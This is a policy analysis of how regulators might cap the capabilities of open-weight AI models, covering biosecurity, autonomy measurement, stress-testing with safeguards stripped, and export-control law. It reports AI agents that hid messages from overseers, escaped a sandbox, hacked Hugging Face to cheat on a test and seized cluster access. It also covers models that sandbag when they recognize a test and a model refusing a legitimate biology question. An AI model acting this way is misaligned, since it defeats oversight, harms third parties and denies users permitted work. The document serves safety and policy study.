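Developers of language models can also filter their own training text. Reflection AI removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from Beam's training text, but it plans filters aimed at particular harms only for future models. OpenAI limits who can use its specialist biology model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a program, announced in May, that supports trusted developers working on biodefense.

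### Whether biology needs the strictest line

The main argument for a strict biological ceiling, which Amodei has made, is that vaccines take a long time to produce and distribute. OpenAI similarly says that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards". A contagious agent can also spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to harm. A delay of a few months could give cyber defenders a useful head start but would achieve much less in biology, so a biological ceiling might have to stay in place for years.

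How much a ceiling would prevent depends on whether knowledge is the main thing would-be attackers lack. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* argues that historically it has been. It gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and motivation but chose the wrong strain when it tried to use anthrax in 1993. A good model might have corrected that mistake. The paper also cites an illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas home, which police and the FBI raided in January 2026, as a sign that would-be attackers can already get the materials.

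Skeptics think that materials and laboratory skill are a larger obstacle than information. NTIA wrote in 2024 that information might not be the highest barrier, because someone still has to make the agent, which takes expertise and equipment. The Active Site trial supports this view, since about 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks even with a working laboratory and free supplies. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that a drug-discovery model run in reverse can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, yet many scientists consider existing protections sufficient, which could be right if designing a molecule is much easier than making it.

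Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that skeptics treat very different skills as one barrier. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience, but people can learn basic techniques in weeks, and about 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a contest to engineer biological systems. They argue that the simplest route to a weapon needs only the basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because the details would be dangerous to publish. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to culture cells, which supports the argument about individual techniques. The trial gives less support to the idea that novices can carry out a whole sequence of techniques.

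A strict ceiling would also hinder legitimate biologists. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, a question about a method for preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered it, and an expert molecular biologist gave their best reports 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for the older Claude Opus 5. One question and one grader are weak evidence of the models' quality, but biologists who get such refusals from closed models have a good reason to want capable open ones.

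If materials are the bottleneck, then screening DNA orders, as the Action Plan requires of federally funded institutions, should prevent more harm than a ceiling. Screening works the same way whichever model a customer has used, including models already downloaded, and it does not stop anyone from publishing weights. But little public evidence shows how well it works in practice, and AI could weaken it. Kimi K3's 46.2 percent on the screening task came from a computer exercise only, but anyone can download the model. Lawmakers who prefer to rely on screening could set the ceiling at the ability to defeat it reliably. Developers could then publish models with extensive knowledge of biology, as long as those models could not help a customer get a dangerous order past the supplier.

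## Where an autonomy ceiling would be set

Proposals for AI rules use "autonomy" to cover three abilities: working for a long time without supervision, evading human control, and doing the research that produces better AI. A regulator would need a separate ceiling for each. For example, a coding agent that can finish a week-long project alone may still stop as soon as its user tells it to.

### What the lines would be

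A ceiling on long unsupervised work would be set as a maximum task length. No company plan or bill appears to set one. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* comes closest, proposing to hold back models that can replicate and adapt on their own. METR has studied that ability since 2023, when its first public report described how to assess whether AI agents can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. Testers could give Heron, the invented model, a small budget on a sealed network and see whether it can rent servers, install a working copy of itself and earn enough to keep the copy running for a month.

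Executive Order 14110 mentioned models that evade human control through deception, and the AI Kill Switch Act counts resisting a lawful shutdown as an incident, but neither sets a capability level. Setting one is difficult partly because a test can measure either what a model tends to do or what it is able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of tendency, in which models faced a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Such results are useful for judging a hosted model, but ability matters more for a downloaded one, because a user can retrain a cautious model or order it to break into a system. A ceiling for open weights would have to be based on whether a model could escape human control if it tried.

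There are two numerical thresholds for automated AI research. The forum post's is 1.5 times faster progress in algorithms, and the other is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. As METR's Ajeya Cotra summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model crosses Anthropic's threshold when the company's overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause.

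The two thresholds are further apart than the difference between 1.5 and 2, because Anthropic's also counts progress from bigger training runs. Cotra estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

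P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If Heron's horizon is 40 hours and β is 1, Heron would complete 80 percent of 10-hour tasks, half of 40-hour tasks and 20 percent of 160-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR compares the people who set the times to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. A 40-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for a week.

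*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's older tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used a new set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They also tried tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

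The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single model's measurement, which is a problem for a legal threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, if it were as large as the usual differences between people, could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measurement of 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

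### How much AI research models already do

METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

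Anthropic may already have crossed its own threshold. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same document that it had plausibly exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If a company and its evaluator, both with access to internal data, cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator would have trouble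 defending an order based on it.

The companies have also published figures for how much research their models do. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. Anthropic's figure is a share of the company's work, based on ratings by its own models, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that employees chose to hand over.

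A benchmark could serve as a release test, but these two figures could not, because they depend on a company having used the model for months. METR's RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research problems, and METR's time-horizon tasks include some of these problems. In April 2026, METR reported early results in which agents completed coding projects that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

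Even a good benchmark would leave out computing power. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labor and the computing they use for experiments matter equally, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast without extra computing takes four to nine times as much labor, the square of the speedup. Someone who downloads a capable AI model gets the labor but not the chips. Publishing an excellent research model would therefore mostly help companies that already have large data centers, and a threshold based on Anthropic's rate of progress would reflect the company's resources as much as the model's ability.

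### Measurements on open models

METR has measured the autonomy of several open models, but not recently. In June 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models at the time were about as autonomous as the best models of late 2024. Its log of time horizons, which runs to May 2026, lists no open model after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025.

Later public tests have concentrated on cyberattacks. UK AISI, which made the four-to-seven-month estimate, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, but on long exercises it matched only a model from seven months earlier. Open models may be further behind in sustained work than in individual skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has narrowed the gap. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model was substantially more reliable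 over long attacks than earlier open models, though it fully solved none of the hardest challenges. The joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 also focused on cyber capabilities.

The best open model's time horizon can still be roughly estimated. Epoch AI puts open models an average of four months behind closed ones in overall capability, and the British long exercises suggest a lag of seven months. If the closed frontier is at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the best open model would be at 10 to 19 hours. This assumes that the lag in other skills carries over to METR's tasks, which nobody appears to have checked on a current open model.

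### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sealed environments, with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model. Agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service. They used weaknesses in the service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test questions. No person had told them to do any of this. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

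The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and many would not give up on tasks that may have been impossible. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed with each other came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some agents recognized that the hacking was wrong and refused to take part. An OpenAI team had seen the messages and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know the significance of either. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on July 19, after Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion.

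Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at the company examining the agents' behavior for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The events of May and June therefore have less outside confirmation.

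The incident is relevant to open weights because a downloader could also leave out the safeguards that were missing. OpenAI found afterwards that its production instructions and software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) also wrote, in updates to its first disclosure, that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, but a developer could not withdraw published weights this way. The company expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

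But all the models that broke in were closed, so a ceiling on publishing weights would not have prevented the attack. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and used so much reasoning that few people who download a model could afford to do the same. OpenAI reported no case of a model copying its own weights to another system, so the incident is not evidence that a model can survive on its own. Open models also helped defenders, as Hugging Face used them to investigate the attack.

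### Whether open weights need an autonomy ceiling

The best argument for a ceiling is that publishing a model's weights removes a barrier to its escape. A closed model would have to steal its own weights, which its developer can guard. Once the weights are public, anyone can give a copy a goal, and no one can shut down every copy centrally. Each copy still needs expensive hardware, and a hosting company can shut down any it finds. Whether a published model can run indefinitely therefore depends mainly on its ability to obtain computing power and stay hidden. This makes replication a better basis for a ceiling than the length of task a model can complete.

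One objection is that these measures do not correspond to a defined harm. Biological tests at least approximate steps toward a weapon, whereas a model with a 40-hour time horizon might only write accounting software. For automated research, experts disagree about what would happen after a model crossed the line. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but considers runaway progress far from inevitable because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. Regulators could set a precautionary line anyway, but they would struggle to show a court what harm a particular release would cause.

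Customers also pay for long unsupervised work. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI advertises a single 48-hour run in which the model designed a computer chip, and OpenAI promotes Astra as a model people can delegate to with more confidence. If open models stay four to seven months behind, a ceiling at a 40-hour horizon would start to block the best of them, including many used only for programming, by mid-2027. A replication test would probably block fewer models at first, but it would not cleanly separate the dangerous skill either, because renting servers, installing software and paying bills are ordinary office tasks.

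Another objection is that developers' own use of their models may be more dangerous than publication. The July incident happened inside a company, and the acceleration that METR measured is also happening inside companies. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The objection is very strong for automated research, because the companies with enough chips to benefit most generally have capable models already. It is weaker for replication, because publication gives the model to people who may want it to run out of control and who have no security team watching it.

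The time horizon would work better as a trigger for testing than as a ceiling. A regulator could require a replication test for any open model with a horizon above, say, 16 hours, and run it on a version fine-tuned to perform as well as it can. If the horizon estimate were off by a factor of two, the test might be unnecessary or somewhat late, but the error would not by itself keep a useful coding model off the market.

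## Testing a model whose safeguards can be removed

A developer can test a hosted model in the form its customers will use, but testers of an open-weight model have to build something close to the most dangerous version a downloader could make from it. The fullest public example is still OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Its results are out of date because several developers have since published much stronger open models.

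A full test before release would go in this order:

1. Measure the model as the developer plans to ship it.
2. Train away its refusals and measure it again.
3. Train it on relevant data, give it tools such as a web browser, and measure it again.
4. Compare the result with the best model the public can already download.
5. Add a margin for improvements that people will make after release.
6. Decide whether to publish.

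### From the shipped model to the strongest version

Testing the released version mainly measures how often it refuses, and that rate depends heavily on the questions. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), all nine models compared scored between 98 and 99.8 percent on StrongREJECT, a refusal test. On a harder test, FORTRESS Adversarial, Inkling scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 percent. In *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological questions, the best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 47.1 percent for refusing what it should.

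Scores from a model tested with its safeguards in place are useful to a company that plans to use it unmodified, but they can badly mislead a regulator. The shipped gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI's staff retrained it, it beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. Some other models have fewer safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

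OpenAI's team next made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused and was about as capable as before. Testers need to check that the model is still as capable, because *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that some ways of removing refusals make a model's answers worse. A tester who used one of them would underestimate the danger. The paper also found that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

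The team then tried to make gpt-oss as good as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, some of which required finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, it used 264 practice challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

The biology training helped substantially. The model did very well on written questions but still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It beat o3, the closed model OpenAI used as a reference, by one point on one of the four main biology tests and scored below it on the other three. The hacking training made little difference. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time poorly or abandoning promising approaches. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could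 complete any of five simulated network attacks.

### Whose resources the testers should assume

OpenAI's testers imitated a skilled team that had a computing budget of at least $1 million and could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equivalent from scratch. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, assumes a much weaker attacker who is not an expert in developing language models. Meta therefore did not test malicious fine-tuning, though it plans to explore it in future tests.

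Meta's assumption is reasonable for a single user but not for a public release, because ordinary users can download versions that someone more skilled has stripped of safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published *Beyond the Binary*, reports that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared. Making one may not take a professional team. *Kimi K2.5*, a summary of an independent study of that model, reports that one tester cut the model's refusals from 100 percent to 5 percent in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing.

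*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names gpt-oss as the only leading open model whose developer was known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such testing for Inkling, but it describes only training the model to comply, not training it to be better at biology or hacking. It also published no scores from those tests, so outsiders cannot tell how close the result was.

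### Comparing with the best public model

OpenAI compared its retrained gpt-oss with three open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The retrained model was generally the strongest on biology, though often by a small margin. It scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser in tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio.

OpenAI had not retrained the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. This could change a decision under a rule that allowed a release up to two steps better than the best public model. Suppose novices complete fourteen steps with Millrace's fictional model, Heron, at its strongest, and eleven with a rival that has had its refusals removed but no further training. Heron would fail, but if novices would complete thirteen steps with the rival after it received the same training, Heron should pass.

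The baseline also goes out of date quickly. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on a benchmark for turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. The exercises differ from OpenAI's, but a model like gpt-oss would hardly be a useful baseline for hacking now.

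### The margin and the decision

People will keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. A safety margin allows for this by setting the working limit below the real one. If the real limit is ten steps and the margin is three, the working limit is seven, and a model that brings novices to eight steps at its strongest would fail.

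Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open models partly for this reason, but they do not say how much lower. In OpenAI's study, the team tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. However, the study covered only one model and the methods of 2025. A regulator could get a better estimate of the margin needed by retesting old open models with current tools and measuring how much their scores have risen since release. A relative rule would need a smaller margin than an absolute one, because better tools improve the older public models too.

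OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss partly on its study, but also considered how attacks might happen and what safeguards were available. A company can reasonably leave itself that discretion, but a regulator would need to state in advance which score blocks a release. Otherwise, the developer could dispute what every result meant.

### Why small trials cannot enforce a twofold line

For biology, the most direct measure of a model's danger is a trial with people, and the number of participants limits what it can show. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed at a task without the model and 10 percent succeed with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

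n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the trial's power, at 80 percent. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group and roughly 860 in total. This is more than five times the number of participants in the eight-week Active Site laboratory trial.

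The trial has to be so large because successes are rare. If the rates were 20 and 40 percent, also a doubling, about 80 people per group would be enough. The Active Site researchers had expected nearly those rates, so their trial would have been about the right size if more participants had finished.

Even a trial with 430 people per group only shows whether the model helps at all. A model that raised success from 5 to 7.5 percent would be below a twofold threshold, but proving that would take about 1,470 people per group. Trials of a practical size can identify models far from the threshold, but models close to it are harder to classify.

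### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Officials may block a harmless model because the group using it did well by chance. The developer then loses its investment, and hospitals, startups and researchers lose a useful tool. Officials may also approve a dangerous model because the trial was too small to reveal its effect. If the model is then used in an attack, most of the victims will have had no say in its release, and they may not live in the United States.

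The outcome of a small trial depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The table uses an assumed success rate of 5 percent for people working without the model. Either officials have to show that the model helps at all, or the developer has to rule out a doubling of that rate, both with the usual 95 percent confidence.

| People per group | Model doubles success: chance that officials can show it helps | Model has no effect: chance that the developer can rule out a doubling |
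|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 37% |
| 200 | 48% | 63% |
| 430 | 80% | 92% |

With 100 people per group, officials who had to prove danger would miss a real doubling almost three-quarters of the time. If the developer had to prove safety, a completely harmless model would fail more than half the time. Because a release is irreversible, there is a good case for making developers prove safety where the possible harm is a pandemic. That would also give them a reason to pay for a large trial. But a small company might not be able to afford one, so the rule could effectively ban its models unless the government shared the cost.

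Benchmarks are much cheaper, but their results are also uncertain. Wallace and colleagues reported margins of error several points wide on some tests, about as large as the differences between the models. Repeating the same questions reduces the error caused by randomness in a model's answers, but only adding new questions can show whether the original ones were representative.

### Models that recognize tests, and secret questions

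Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognized a test of dangerous capability might deliberately do badly, and its developer could release it because of the falsely low score. Thinking Machines had an outside group, Apollo Research, check Inkling for awareness of being tested and for sabotage.

Fine-tuning gives testers some protection against a model that holds back, because it rewards the model for succeeding. Such a model should improve abruptly after a little training, which would be a warning sign. This works only if testers have good practice tasks, which are scarce for the most dangerous skills.

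A model can also score too high by looking up the answers. OpenAI's testers blocked websites that contained solutions to their hacking challenges, and Thinking Machines gave Inkling no credit on one coding test when it found the solution online. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also looking for test answers.

Keeping test questions private helps prevent both cheating and the spread of hazardous content. For one OpenAI test, scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. Meta used both public and private tests, and kept the questions closest to real biological threats private. However, outsiders cannot check the quality of secret questions, which is also true of the government's classified cyber benchmark. Officials could still publish the number of questions, the scores of human experts and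 well-known models, and the margins of error.

A tester that has the weights can keep its questions secret from the developer by running them on its own computers. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selective set of tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and their overall estimate of its cyber capability is based on a single 41-task benchmark. A release gate should therefore require developers to give testers the weights.

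### Who is qualified to test

Developers currently do most of this testing themselves. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, observes that they measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. They do have the skills, and OpenAI's team used the same training system as for the company's commercial reasoning models. Few outside organizations have anything comparable.

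A developer that wants to publish its model has little reason to search hard for a result that would block the release. Research on tamper resistance (making safeguards hard to undo) shows how much the choice of tester can matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the inventors of these defenses often say they withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, while outside teams have undone even the best within several hundred training steps.

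One solution would be for the developer to supply the training system and computing power, while a government institute or an accredited evaluator chooses the data, decides when to stop training and grades the results. Biology tests would also need specialists who can handle dangerous information, such as those at SecureBio. CAISI and its British counterpart have shown that they can test an open model's hacking ability before release, but their published assessment of Kimi K3 does not describe any fine-tuning.

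### Whether a model could pass by construction

Millrace could try to keep Heron from acquiring the dangerous ability at all, instead of relying on refusals. The best-tested method is to filter hazardous text out of the training data. In a 2025 study, a team including University of Oxford researchers removed 8 to 9 percent of the training data, and the resulting models resisted fine-tuning on more than 300 million tokens of the missing material.

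That is far better than any safeguard added after training, but an attacker could still afford to undo it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that reversing the filtering in the 2025 study would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. They also trained their own protein models without data on viruses. The filtering made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but did little harm to their other abilities. Retraining the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the missing data restored the lost ability and cost at most about $80.

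Filtering the training data can also fail to weaken a capability in the first place. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Removing all of the most hazardous material might have worked better. Testers should also give a filtered model the missing documents to read, because a user could do the same.

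Newer methods are meant to make relearning harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual words or pieces of words instead of whole documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by periodically training a model to get worse at the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. With medicine as a harmless stand-in for that subject, their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. Yet by the 6ND estimate, that retraining takes only 1.3 × 10^16 operations, or about 40 seconds on one chip at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume. The advantage over filtering grew with the size of the model, but nobody has shown that this trend would continue up to the size of Kimi K3.

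Another drawback of filtering is that it produces only one version of a model. AE Studio and Anthropic developed a modular training method that addresses this. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. During training, text on a subject mainly changes that subject's module. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its servers for approved laboratories.

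In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the resulting model was similarly resistant to hostile fine-tuning. When half the training data had no subject labels, deletion worked better than filtering. Amodei has called this research promising for open weights, but Anthropic has not used it in its commercial models. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. They measured how well a model predicted text about a subject, but a model that predicts cybersecurity text poorly might still be good at hacking if it is an excellent programmer.

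None of these methods justifies skipping the test, but they could help a model pass it. Suppose Millrace retrains Heron without hazardous biology text, and novices complete only five steps after testers remove its refusals. When the testers fine-tune Heron on the missing text, novices complete eleven steps. If anyone can download that text, the regulator should use the higher figure and block the release. If the text is mostly restricted data that few people could obtain, five steps may be the fairer estimate, and the regulator could allow Heron to be published for as long as the data stayed restricted.

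## Legal power to stop a release and its limits

Suppose testers find that Heron, the invented model, exceeds every proposed ceiling, and Millrace announces that it will publish the weights on Friday. A real case could look similar. MacCarthy (2026) noted in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although the previous version had got into and altered an outside company's systems during a security test.

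Officials would probably start by asking Millrace to wait, as they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the voluntary federal review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Millrace's lawyers would want to know whether the government could carry out that threat against an open release.

### The exclusion for published technology

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control what Americans may send abroad. The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. They do not stop one American from giving a file to another. But the publisher of a public download page cannot tell which users are American, so a license requirement on the page would in practice prevent publication altogether.

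The main legal obstacle is section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations. The current text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, excludes unclassified technology or software from the regulations once it "has been made available to the public" without restrictions on passing it along, and posting it on an open website is enough. The bureau kept this exclusion when it last rewrote the definition, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), although one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" and another warned of intentional abuse.

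Heron's weights are still on Millrace's servers, so the exclusion does not cover them yet. It is less clear whether Millrace would need a license to publish them. The government could rely on the words "has been made" to argue that the file remains subject to the regulations until the public can download it, and that uploading it would send it abroad. Older official guidance supports Millrace's position. In an example from Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a scientist needs no license to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". GovInfo (2001) has the same example in that year's official edition. The current section does not repeat the phrase, but it still exempts papers and datasets submitted for publication. Millrace probably has the better reading, since an exclusion for published material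 would do little if people needed a license to publish.

However, Commerce could add an exception to section 734.7 for the weights of models above a set capability. The section already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception is a close precedent because it keeps a file under export control even after someone has posted it online. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would let Commerce make the change without first inviting public comment. But in January 2025, Commerce exempted published weights from its new export rule.

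Officials could not get around the exclusion by classifying Heron as secret. The executive order on classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and Millrace developed Heron privately.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, had come out earlier that week. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company. BIS had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China.

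The letter did not explain the security concern. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

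Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The European Union, which had just negotiated access to Mythos, lost it within days.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examined the two legal provisions that the letter cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that regulation against every foreign person.

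It was also doubtful that answering a user's prompt is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that a user never receives the model's weights or source code, and that BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

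A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, a letter from Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). That probably left the court with little to decide in the lawsuit.

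### What the directive implies for an open release

The government would have a stronger case that publishing Heron is an export. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. A letter to Millrace would therefore avoid the weakest part of the case against Anthropic. But Millrace would have a stronger claim than Anthropic to the exclusion for published technology, because it would be giving the weights to everyone.

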